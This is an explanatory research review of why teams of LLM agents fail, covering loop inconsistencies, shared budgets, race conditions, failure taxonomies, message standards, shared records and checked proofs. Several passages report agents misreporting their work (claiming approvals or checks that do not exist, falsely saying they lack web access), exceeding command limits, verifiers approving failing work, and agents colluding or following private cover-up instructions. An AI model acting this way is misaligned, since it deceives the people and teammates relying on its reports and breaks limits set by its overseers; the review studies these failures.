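Suppose each pair of agents checks only that it can convert a length and then reverse the conversion. Dividing by 25 and then multiplying by 25 returns the original 1000 mm, so that check passes, as do the other two. The error appears only when a length goes all the way around the loop.

A network of reversible translations is consistent exactly when every loop returns what went in. A large network can have an enormous number of loops, but software needs to check only

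links − agents + separate groups

of them. The beam has three links, three agents and one group, so one check is enough.

The beam is a slightly odd example of a team in which every agent is right, since one conversion factor is wrong and a table of units would expose it. A loop can also close despite errors. If the cost agent too took an inch to be 25 mm, it would multiply by 0.025 and get exactly 1 m back. When the loop fails to close, the check doesn't show which link is wrong.

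Forecasts are a better example. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) considers one component that gives the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election and another that gives the Democrats 60%. Either forecast is reasonable alone, but they can't both be right. In one test, four agents were each given a different sector and estimated the chance that the largest stock-market launch by a US AI startup in 2026 would come from it. The four sectors covered every possibility, so the chances should have summed to 1. They summed to 2.50 because no agent knew that the others' sectors made up the rest.

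Kotawala measures such failures by the distance from the forecasts to the nearest set that could all be true together. For four exclusive outcomes whose forecasts sum to S, this is usually |S − 1|/√4, or 0.75 here. The distance was above zero in 33% to 94% of 1,876 groups of related questions, depending on how the questions were related. Separate estimates rarely sum to exactly 1, and the count includes tiny discrepancies, so these percentages make the problem look worse than it is. Software can repair the forecasts by moving them to the nearest consistent set, so that 60% and 60% become 50% and 50%. Three attempts to have the LLMs solve the problem themselves, including one that told them how the questions were related, failed or made it worse.

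Pairwise checks are enough when the agents' shared facts connect them in a tree. A team forms a tree if a planner passes work to a coder, which passes it to a tester, or if every agent checks only with a coordinator that holds all the shared facts. Once three agents each share something with the other two, they form a loop, and pairwise checks are no longer guaranteed to be enough.

Heng looked for such loops in public data from a competition in which programs match terms across seven vocabularies about academic conferences. A chain of "same as" links can start at one term in a vocabulary, such as "Author", pass through other vocabularies and return to a different term in the first, such as "Author of paper". No single link looks wrong, but together they merge two terms that the vocabulary keeps apart. Of the 45 networks of links from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained an identity collision of this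 kind that no pairwise check could detect. A collision is only a warning sign that a link may be wrong. In the 2025 data, 41.7% of the links on such chains were missing from the competition's reference answers, compared with 27.0% of other links.

Heng then had agents choose which links to keep in 40 tasks, each built around a known collision. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when agents keep correct links and drop wrong ones.

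| | Collisions left | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent sees all the links | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Each agent sees one pair of vocabularies | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| The same, with a pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| The same, with a check of the whole network | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The network check found every collision but lowered the quality of the result. Each agent on a faulty chain deleted its own link, so the team removed 47 links to resolve nine collisions. Detecting a contradiction is much easier than deciding whose work to change. The agent that could see everything did best, so keeping the job with one agent may be the simplest remedy when the material fits in one context. The 9 of 40 figure isn't a natural rate, because every task contained a collision to begin with.

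### A budget that belongs to no one

A team may also have a limit that none of its agents can see. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each job among a planner that reads the full requirements, an executor that edits the files and a verifier that approves the result. Heng gave such teams one task with a limit of 20 commands shared by all three agents, and ran each arrangement five times.

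| | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | Median 70 |
| Team that can see the running count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| Harness blocks the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 in every run |
| Executor limited to 14, verifier to 6 | 0 of 5 | At most 20 |

Enforcement clearly worked, and the enforced runs made about as much progress on the task as the others. However, the result comes from five runs per arrangement, on one task with one model, and the author, Heng, has some commercial interest in agents. Heng works at Tote, which sells checkout systems for fuel stations and convenience shops, according to NACS's *Spinx Switches to AI POS System* (2026). Tote also sells an AI agent for shop staff, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Loop Neighborhood Markets claims agentic technology breakthrough*.

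The teams may not have failed for the reason Heng gives. The theory concerns agents that spend at the same time. If a budget of 10 is untouched, two agents can each see that a spend of 6 is allowed, and together they spend 12. But TeamBench is a single-pass workflow in which agents pass files to one another. If they take turns, an agent that sees "20 of 20 used" has all the information it needs to stop. Overspending then looks more like ignoring a limit than a conflict between simultaneous spends, and a better model could avoid it.

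Single agents exceed their budgets too. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, told small coding models that they had 1,532 tokens for a task, but didn't enforce the limit or show them a running count. In 22% of runs, the agent continued until it hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, compared with 25% when it had no stated budget. Better models may not solve this by themselves. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how strong an agent was and how well it predicted its remaining resource use, though training improved the predictions.

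A real race requires agents that run at the same time. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test in which three agents share 60 units and each expects to need up to 31. In one version, the software checks the balance before each call but records the units used only afterwards, so all three agents can pass the check while the balance is still 60. In a related condition with a larger budget, three calls used 69 units in total, which would have exceeded this limit. No agent would have made a mistake, so a better model wouldn't help. The solution is to reserve the units before each call. The first reservation leaves 29 units, so the next agent has to wait until the first returns what it didn't use.

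The same thing happens to files and records. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry at the same time, and some of their work silently disappeared in all 20 trials. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams that divided the work among themselves had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance. *Position* (2026), a paper on concurrency in multi-agent systems, argues that LLM agents are especially prone to such clashes because they take a long time to respond, so what an agent has read may be out of date by the time it acts.

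### What it means for the harness to own the state

Heng would have the harness hold the current state and check each proposed action against it. To catch outdated information, the harness records the version of everything an agent has read and blocks the agent's action if any of it has since changed. If the storage agent backs up a table at 02:10 and someone adds rows at 02:30, the harness would stop the database agent from emptying the table based on the 02:10 backup.

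Heng tested this in τ²-bench's simulated telephone support by changing a figure after the agent had read it. The agent acted on the old figure in all 10 runs with ordinary checks of the current state, and in none with version checks. In other runs, Heng silently undid a change the agent had made. Agents with ordinary checks scored 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the job as done. When the harness detected the reversal and notified the agent, the score was 1.00. Heng caused all these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often they occur in normal use.

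The harness also has to store the right facts. If it records only that some commands are left, it can't determine whether to allow a request for five. The facts it needs can change with the rules, as Heng showed in 200 simulated purchasing projects without an LLM. When the rules changed, a harness that kept its old rules and facts accepted 3,961 invalid actions. One with the new rules but the old facts blocked 2,618 valid actions. A third repeatedly searched for two situations that had the same stored facts but needed different decisions, and added a fact to distinguish them. It made neither error, with 28% of the overhead of tracking every available fact.

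An owner keeps the team within its limit whether or not the limit is sensible, so enforcement can mean that the team solves fewer tasks. When Nabi and colleagues enforced the 1,532-token limit without announcing it, the share of tasks solved fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, though each solved task used about a twelfth as many tokens.

A harness protects only what it measures. In Heng's first 27 runs, the guard made no difference because it counted entries in an internal ledger instead of the commands the teams ran, which numbered 22 to 67 against a limit of 20. Similarly, a harness that copied "backup finished" from the storage agent's message into its own records would let the database agent empty the tables even if there were no backup, so it has to check that the backup exists.

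Making another agent the owner is riskier, because that agent can also ignore information it receives. In *TeamBench*, Kim and colleagues found that verifiers approved 49% of the failing work they judged.

### Better models, more information or one owner

Giving a single agent everything the team knows can help tell these failures apart. If it fails too, the model may not be good enough, or the team may lack a fact. If it succeeds, the team has what it needs but does worse because the work is divided. Mediratta and colleagues also ran their conflicting requests with agents that had the grading tests. One agent with both requests succeeded 98% of the time, which shows that the model could do the work, while two agents unaware of each other succeeded 38% of the time.

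*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents working on a shop's software. One speeds it up by storing copies of prices, and changes the existing update function to clear a copy whenever its price changes. The other adds a bulk update that writes straight to the database, which leaves the old copies in place. Each change passes its own tests, but together they make the shop charge 100 for something that now costs 80. A message between the agents can supply much of the information they lack about each other's work.

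Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks with clashes of this kind into Django, a widely used web framework. The combined changes failed in 97% of runs, and a message describing the other agent's change rescued 82%. Those messages described finished work completely and accurately, which agents working at the same time may be unable to do. Clashes also seem rare in code that people have reviewed. Only one of 834 runs on pairs of real changes from Django's history failed this way, probably because developers had already made the changes compatible.

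| What goes wrong | What can fix it |
|---|---|
| An agent ignores a limit it can see | A better model, or a harness that enforces the limit |
| An agent guesses when it could ask | A better model, provided someone has the answer |
| A teammate has the fact but hasn't shared it | A message |
| No one on the team has the fact | A new observation, such as opening the log |
| Views agree in pairs but not around a loop | One agent that sees everything, or software that checks the loop |
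| Two agents spend or write at the same time | One owner for the shared state, or a separate share for each agent |

Which failures need a better model and which need more information can change. A better model is more likely to notice that it lacks a fact and look it up, so new tools let agents get some choices right that they previously couldn't. But careful checking doesn't prevent two agents from spending the same money, because one can spend it after the other checks the balance and before it acts. To prevent this, something has to reserve the amount first.

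## How much of multi-agent failure do these faults explain?

Race conditions, missing facts and ignored limits can make a team fail even if its agents never hallucinate or misunderstand each other. Existing studies don't measure what share of failures would disappear without hallucination and misunderstanding. In a collection of more than 1,600 labelled runs, at most about half of the recorded problems could involve either fault, and many of the same problems also appeared in runs that succeeded.

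### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks for running teams of agents. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company, with agents as chief executive, programmer and tester. The teams wrote programs, solved maths problems and did general assistant tasks. Most ran on GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the mix of problems may be different today.

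Six experts read about 150 of the runs and sorted the problems they found into 14 types. Three experts then labelled 15 runs independently, in batches of five, and revised the definitions after each batch. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the labellers agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance.

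The 0.88 measures agreement among people who had just worked out the definitions together. OpenAI's o1, an LLM, labelled the full collection. It matched the experts on 94% of decisions, but most problems are absent from most runs, so they would agree about 74% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.94 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.77. The model found 77% of the problems the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the problems it marked.

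Cemri and colleagues have no category for hallucination or semantic inconsistency, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Problem | Share of labels | Could it be one of the two faults? |
|---|---|---|
| **System design** | **44.2%** | |
| Repeats finished steps | 15.7% | Neither |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | Neither |
| Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% | Inconsistency, if the agent read them differently |
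| Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Neither |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Neither |
| **Misalignment between agents** | **32.4%** | |
| Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2% | Hallucination, if the agent misreports what it does |
| Drifts off the task | 7.4% | Neither |
| Makes an assumption instead of asking | 6.8% | Either |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Neither |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | Neither |
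| Withholds information | 0.9% | Neither |
| **Verification** | **23.5%** | |
| Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Hallucination, if the agent reports an unsupported pass |
| Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% | Neither |
| Ends too early | 6.2% | Neither |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of labels rather than runs, since a run can have several labels. The four types that could involve either fault make up 41%. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring agent teams, also links hallucination to restarted conversations and drifting off the task. Adding those two brings the total to about 51%. The true share is probably well below this, because these problems all have other possible causes.

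Hallucination may also cause some of the failures that the table puts in other categories. Cemri and colleagues accept that model limits, including hallucination, cause some failures, but they chose to look for patterns that a better system could fix. One failure in their runs could be labelled in more than one way. A phone agent had the required username format but didn't give it to its supervisor, which didn't ask for it and kept failing to log in. They label this as withholding information. It also fits "makes an assumption instead of asking", and if the two agents used "username" to mean different things, it was semantic inconsistency.

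Agents can also hallucinate when they don't ask for missing information. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a test called NoisyToolBench, in which models given requests with missing details tended to invent plausible values instead of asking.

The two faults also appeared in only a minority of the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues labelled, and vague descriptions made up a minority of the errors in the PARLEY puzzles.

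### Two figures that people misread

An earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' work covered just over 200 runs, and papers still cite its breakdown of failures. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that breakdown as 41.77% specification, 36.94% misalignment and 21.30% verification. The first two add up to about 79%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes that 79% as coming from specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations".

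The categories can't support that reading, because they group problems by type and don't rule out the model as the cause. For example, an agent's failure to follow a clear requirement falls under system design, even though Cemri and colleagues list the model's limits among the possible reasons for it.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also write that multi-agent systems fail "in production" between 41% and 87% of the time. Those rates come from benchmarks, so they don't show how often a company's agents fail at work. The frameworks also didn't all run on the same benchmark, so the range doesn't show which is most reliable.

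### Why a label doesn't establish a cause

A problem can occur in a failed run without causing the failure. To check for this, Cemri and colleagues had an LLM label the problems in runs of two frameworks, without telling it which runs had succeeded.

| Share of runs with the problem | ChatDev, succeeded | ChatDev, failed | MetaGPT, succeeded | MetaGPT, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 10% | 15% | 8% | 17% |
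| Checks incorrectly | 20% | 25% | 17% | 28% |
| Makes an assumption instead of asking | 10% | 5% | 8% | 6% |
| Disobeys the task's requirements | 20% | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 0% | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Successful runs were slightly more likely than failed ones to include agents that made assumptions instead of asking, but the numbers are very small. The percentages are consistent with 30 runs per framework, of which 10 succeeded for ChatDev and 12 for MetaGPT. Withheld information appeared only in failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that it is especially damaging, but it seems to have appeared in only one run per framework.

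The ChatDev figures illustrate how a fault can be labelled in many more failures than it caused. In four of the 30 runs, an agent acted differently from its stated reasoning, and three of those four runs failed. Of the other 26 runs, 17 failed, or 65%. At that rate, about 2.6 of the four would have failed without the mismatch. Even if the mismatch caused the whole difference, it would explain only about 0.4 of the 20 failures, or 2%, although 15% of the failed runs have the label. Four runs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the full collection could have the same gap between labels and causes.

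Changing one part of a system gives better evidence. With the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, ChatDev didn't recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 3 of 100 for MetaGPT. That problem must come largely from the framework. Agents acted differently from their stated reasoning in 20 and 16 runs, so the framework made little difference there. (With CodeLlama, a weaker model, the figures were 93 and 18, so a framework can make this problem much worse too.)

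Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer roles raised the number of successes on 32 small programs from 8 (25.0%) to 11 (34.4%). Sending the work back until the agent playing the chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews raised it to 13 (40.6%). Some failures could therefore be fixed without a better model, but we can't tell from these results what caused them, because an extra round of review can catch a hallucination, a misreading or an ordinary bug.

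### What "misalignment" contains

Failures of shared meaning seem to belong in the misalignment category. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) searched the runs with a misalignment label for cases where an agent clearly acted without considering what a teammate knew, believed or intended.

They excluded 258 runs in which the only "teammate" was a program that executed code, so no misunderstanding between agents was possible. Of 242 other runs, 39 (16%) met their criteria. In one, a supervisor and the agent running a music service had different assumptions about which credential the job required. The supervisor worked with account passwords, but the other agent needed an access token.

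The 16% probably underestimates misunderstanding, because Ishfaq and Melo kept a run only if they could write a clear question about it with a clear answer. The share ranged from 28 of 53 MetaGPT runs with GPT-4o to none of 86 with CodeLlama. Still, most of the runs labelled as misalignment didn't clearly show one agent misjudging another.

Some multi-agent failures come from formatting errors rather than hallucination or semantic inconsistency. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework that needs its model to list new team members in a fixed format. With a small Qwen model, 53% of the errors on one benchmark and 57% on another occurred because the model got the format wrong and the team never produced an answer. Newer models are probably better at following the format.

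Deployed agents also fail in mundane ways. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, *Token Budgets* lists 63 documented incidents from live systems, including runaway loops and endless retries. The list focuses on wasted resources, so it can't show how common such incidents are compared with hallucination.

### Agents that work for different parties

Cemri and colleagues studied teams with a common goal, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that act for different people or companies, such as a buyer's agent negotiating with a seller's. It draws on more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in law, sales, security and other fields, with agents running on recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6.

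Each agent had its own files, tools and passwords in a sealed container, and could reach the others only by message. The researchers could therefore compare what an agent said it had done with the container's record of what it did.

They sorted the failures into 20 types. Several resemble hallucination, as when an agent says a document is unavailable without asking the teammate that has it, says it lacks an ability it has, or claims to have done something it hasn't. Others resemble semantic inconsistency, as when two parties file records that should match but don't, or a price ceiling is lost when one agent passes an instruction to another. Many resemble neither, as when a lead agent never contacts its teammates, files its work before they reply, reveals its client's private limits, or colludes with rival buyers.

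One false report could decide the result for the whole team. In one scenario, a team had to name the winner of the 2026 World Cup, and only one agent could reach the web. The sandbox blocked that agent's built-in browsing tool twice. The agent never tried the command line, which would have worked, and told its teammate that it had no web access. The team scored zero. In another run, an agent in the same position used the command line and found that Spain had won, and its team got full marks.

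Agents also falsely reported their own actions in negotiations. A specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record where it should have been. The equivalent in the staging task is the storage agent writing "backup finished" when no backup exists.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked a teammate's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, and at least one objected to a claim it doubted. That agent's teammate, an analyst, had presented text from an AI-generated search summary as an exact quotation, and withdrew the claim after the objection. But if agents rarely check each other's facts, even an occasional hallucination can do a lot of damage.

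A task's score may not reflect the harm these faults cause. In one legal memo, the lead agent wrote that it hadn't reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. A specialist on the team had the report, but the lead had never contacted any of its teammates. The memo still scored 0.75 out of 1. In a zoning case, the report scored 0.91 even though the only other agent had the extracts described as missing.

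Deception complicates the count further. Some agents had private instructions to cover something up. In one security scenario, a lead with such instructions isolated the wrong computer. The analyst identified the right computer and objected, but then entered the wrong one in the official record. Without the logs, an investigator couldn't tell a false statement by the lead from a hallucination.

Shekkizhar and colleagues don't give a rate for each type of failure, and they relied partly on automated labels, so their work can't show which type is most common. It does show that many failures begin before any agent says anything false. Lead agents tended to contact teammates when the task named the documents those teammates held, but not when it didn't. In 46 runs, leads running on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sent no messages and never mentioned the other agents, so their teammates had nothing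 to misread.

### Two agents, one program

CooperBench offers a cleaner comparison, because the same tasks can be given to one agent or two. Khatua and colleagues wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In a pair, each agent is assigned one feature and works in its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other but can't see each other's assigned feature or files. The benchmark then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests. The features are always compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions conflict, so the agents need to coordinate.

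Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that added both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall is unavoidable if every new agent brings another feature that has to work. But if each feature succeeded or failed independently, success would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

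The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause:

| Main cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations | 42% | An agent hears exactly what its partner will add, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check, reports that it has added it, and the code isn't there |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

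Broken commitments are the closest to hallucination, at least when the agent also claims to have kept its promise. Its partner can't see that agent's copy of the code, so it has little choice but to believe the claim. Wrong expectations are harder to classify because the message is true and clear, but the receiver doesn't act on it, though it may understand it. When a question goes unanswered, the problem is a lack of information.

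By this count, hallucination could be the main cause of up to about a third of the failures. The sample is small, so 16 runs out of 50 is consistent with anything from about 19% to 45%.

Semantic inconsistency may be present in a failure even when no category names it. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Each made its own assumption, much as the database and storage agents might each assume a different meaning of "clean up". Their changes merged cleanly, but the task failed.

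### The cost of dividing the work

Some failures that look like misunderstandings may simply result from splitting a job among agents. Each agent sees less of the problem and spends some of its effort on messages. In CooperBench, agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication. In Kim and colleagues' tests, even the best kind of team did barely better than one agent with the same total reasoning budget.

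Many comparisons aren't this careful. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite Ao and colleagues' argument that if a team gets more tools, text or searches than a single agent, nobody can tell whether the teamwork or the extra information made the difference. The same problem arises when a team does worse because each member has less information.

To control for this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov kept the model, tools and prompt template the same across five ways of organising agents. Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, without web search. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference between any two arrangements. This is only weak evidence that organisation doesn't matter, because 100 questions can't reliably reveal moderate differences. The study also didn't equalise the amount of computing each arrangement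 used. And since no agent had information that the others lacked, messages had little chance to improve or worsen the forecasts.

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Khatua and colleagues answer the objection about dividing the work. Pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so the division doesn't make the tasks impossible. Even when each agent could add its own feature alone, pairs of agents using the best models failed about half the time.

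Inconsistency within each agent could explain part of that result, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. For this to explain all of it, each agent would have to succeed on only about 71% of attempts at a feature it can add (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The human comparison also doesn't show that semantic problems cause the agents' failures, since the new version lists trouble with version-control tools (software that tracks and combines code changes) among the main causes.

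The gap persists in at least one newer model. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, pairs of Claude Opus 4.8 agents did much worse than a single agent, even when they could message each other.

The most direct way to measure how much a fault contributes to failure is to remove it and run the task again. The few experiments that come close to this have produced different results. Error-free sharing of what each agent had seen made Szlatincsán and colleagues' household agents faster but no more successful. Success rose sharply when Li and colleagues gave a planner and an actor the true state of a puzzle, which corrected both the agents' errors and their disagreements. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, most of the gap between one agent and two disappeared once each agent had the text of the other's request and an instruction to solve both.

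## Do message standards, shared records and checkers keep meaning aligned?

A company that buys its agents usually can't retrain the models they run on, but it can change the format of their messages, the records they share and the checks their work has to pass. A format helps the receiver read a message and a shared record helps it find one, but neither affects whether the message is true. A strong checker does affect this, and teams of agents that had one have completed some of the largest proofs in mathematics. Few tasks have a checker that strong, and even for those proofs, people had to make sure the agents were proving the right thing.

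### Messages defined by what the sender believes

Agents exchanged standard messages long before LLMs. KQML, a language US researchers developed in the early 1990s, labels each message with the act it performs, such as telling or asking, and names the vocabulary its content uses. FIPA, a standards body that began work in 1996, published a similar language with stricter definitions. Under FIPA's rules, an agent may "inform" another of a claim only if it believes the claim, intends the receiver to believe it too, and doesn't think the receiver already has a view on the matter.

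These rules forbid lies but not honest mistakes. A storage agent that wrongly believes the backup finished may send "backup finished" without breaking them.

The rules are also impossible to enforce. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that an observer can't see what an agent believes or intends, and so can't verify that it follows the rules. He argued for defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent that sends "backup finished" would then be committed to the claim that the backup exists, whatever the agent believes, and anyone who can open the backup log could check that claim.

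The objection applies to LLM agents too, because an agent from another company receives only the text.

### One valid message, two meanings

Today's main protocols don't cover what agents believe. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how agents connect to tools and data. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, standardises how agents contact each other. Acharya (2026) points out in *Semantic Consensus* that both let agents talk without ensuring that they agree on what they are doing.

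Suppose a shop's sales agent sends its warehouse agent this message:

`{"order": "A-1047", "status": "complete"}`

A sales agent and a warehouse agent exchange messages in an agreed format, which requires an order number and a status of "open", "complete" or "cancelled". The sales agent marks an order "complete" once the customer has finished ordering and paid, but the warehouse agent takes "complete" to mean that the customer has the goods. The warehouse agent therefore files the order away and ships nothing. No software reports an error, because the message is valid and both agents parse it identically.

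Typed fields, which accept only certain kinds of value, catch some mistakes, such as a misspelt status, a missing order number or a paragraph of prose where the warehouse needs one word. More specific fields can also remove this ambiguity. If the shop replaces "status" with "paid_at", "shipped_at" and "delivered_at", the sales agent fills in only the first, and the warehouse agent can see that it still has to ship the order.

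Typed fields remove an ambiguity only if someone foresees it, and a new one may take its place. "Delivered" could mean "left at the door" to one agent and "signed for" to another. A shared vocabulary can settle this by defining each term, but each agent still has to apply the definition correctly. Neither typed fields nor definitions stop an agent from inventing a delivery time.

### Comparing intentions before agents act

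Acharya calls the underlying problem Semantic Intent Divergence, meaning that agents with a shared goal interpret it inconsistently because each sees different information. In one example, a support agent marks a complaint "resolved with refund" while a compliance agent puts a hold on the same customer's transactions. Each action makes sense alone, but together they produce a refund on a frozen account.

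The formal definition concerns results more than interpretations. If two agents plan the action sequences π₁ and π₂ from a starting state S₀, the combined result is

S′ = apply(π₁, π₂, S₀)

The agents diverge if their actions contradict each other, if the company's procedures could never lead to S′, or if S′ breaks company policy. This definition is broader than semantic inconsistency because it includes two agents that allocate 50 and 40 units from a stock of 60, even if they understand the goal and each other perfectly. However, it excludes agents that interpret a goal differently but happen to reach an acceptable result.

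In the proposed system, each agent registers what it is about to do, which records it will affect and what state it expects to leave them in. Software compares these plans with a model of the company's procedures, which might specify that a loan can't be both approved and rejected. The system resolves conflicts between plans by company policy, then by which agent has more authority, and then by which registered first. A person handles any conflicts that remain.

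Acharya tested this on 600 simulated runs of four office workflows, such as order fulfilment.

| | Share of conflicts found | Share of alarms that were real | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | | | 0.2% |
| Typed messages | 21.4% | 100% | 0.8% |
| A judge that reviews finished actions | 66.3% | 93.2% | 25.1% |
| Comparing plans, no shared vocabulary | 65.4% | 28.7% | 100% |
| Comparing plans, with shared vocabulary | 65.2% | 27.9% | 100% |

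The 100% completion rate is much weaker evidence than it looks, because no LLM took part. The simulation generated the agents' behaviour, and Acharya set the judge's accuracy in advance from published figures. The completion rates are also hard to reconcile with the detection rates. A completed workflow is supposed to end without unresolved conflicts, yet the system completed every workflow while missing about a third of the conflicts. The judge found slightly more conflicts, but only a quarter of its workflows were completed. The difference in completion must come largely from how the simulation treats a conflict that software flags before the agents act.

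Acharya credits the shared vocabulary with preventing false alarms, such as treating "approve" and "approved" as a clash. But the alarms were slightly less accurate with the vocabulary than without it, so this experiment doesn't show a benefit. With or without it, there were about 2.6 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if a blocked agent can try again, as Acharya assumes, but not if a person has to handle each alarm.

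With real agents, the system would also face a version of Singh's objection, because a registered plan is only the agent's own account of what it will do. The sales and warehouse agents could both register order A-1047 as "complete", and the software would count this as agreement even if they meant different things by it. Comparing interpretations did help live agents in Li and colleagues' puzzles, where the forms covered specific facts that both agents could observe.

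### What agents do with a shared record

With a shared record, such as a common file or database, agents don't have to work out which teammate needs each fact. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use a shared record without being told it was shared.

Each run had four copies of one model, and two of them needed each other's results. In one run, the first agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and the second the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Each agent could work out only its own sum (34 or 39), so it needed the other's to get the product, 1,326. The prompts described a store for saving intermediate work and never mentioned other agents. The researchers tested nine models and built the experiment twice, independently, to see whether the results would hold.

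Agents almost always read the entries they found. Among runs where a listing of the store showed an agent another agent's entry, an agent went on to read another agent's entry in 213 of 215 runs in the first version and 280 of 286 in the second.

The models differed in how often they saved information to the store. In the first version, at least one of the two agents saved its half in all 50 runs with GPT-6 Astra, but in only 9 of 50 with Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 could use a record well but rarely added to it. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, its pairs succeeded in 48 of 50 runs in the first version and all 50 in the second. When the store started empty, they succeeded in none and one, respectively.

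Telling agents to "check your workspace again before submitting" also made a large difference. With that instruction, GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries in all 50 runs. Without it, they did so in 1 of 50, in both versions of the experiment. Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the instruction none looked again after its partner had written to it. Agents without the instruction also saved their own half less often. A company that sets up a shared record therefore needs to tell its agents when to write to it and when to check it again.

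The record didn't ensure that entries meant the same thing to every agent. In the run with the digit sums, the other two agents were each working out the eighth term of a different sequence, and both saved their answer as "eighth_term". The second answer, 77, replaced the first, 52. When the agent that had saved 52 read the entry back, it recognised that 77 was wrong for its own task and submitted 52.

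That agent could catch the problem because it could redo the sum, but the pair with the digit sums couldn't do this. If the second agent had saved 38 instead of 39, the first would presumably have multiplied 34 by 38 and submitted 1,292. Abrahamsson and colleagues didn't plant false entries, so they didn't measure how often this would happen. But the entries gave no author or source, and the agents read nearly everything they saw, so a false entry would probably spread as easily as a true one.

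The researchers recommend logging who wrote each entry and giving agents separate storage unless they are meant to share. A log makes a false entry easier to trace, and a harness that tracks versions can detect an outdated one, but neither ensures that an entry is true. Retrieved documents helped agents in debates by adding outside information, whereas a record that agents fill themselves contains only what they already believe.

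### Why a false lemma can't spread

In mathematics, software can check an entry before other agents rely on it. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the final result depends on 29,511 theorems produced during the run.

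The agents needed a shared record as well as a checker. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes similar trouble in long proofs, including statements that drift and local repairs that damage distant work. Its agents also share one plan, kept as a Lean file.

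In the graph, unlike in an ordinary record, an agent can't mark its own statement as proved. It has to submit a proof, which the platform accepts only if Lean confirms that each step follows. Other agents can build on a lemma (an intermediate theorem) before anyone has proved it, but their results count only once the lemma has a proof too. Agents can waste a great deal of work building on a false lemma, but it can't make the final theorem wrong, because a false lemma has no valid proof and everything that depends on it stays unproved.

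To avoid that waste, agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma. Before anyone had written a proof that used it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Later that day, after a teammate objected to another approved statement, the agent that had approved it rechecked it and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

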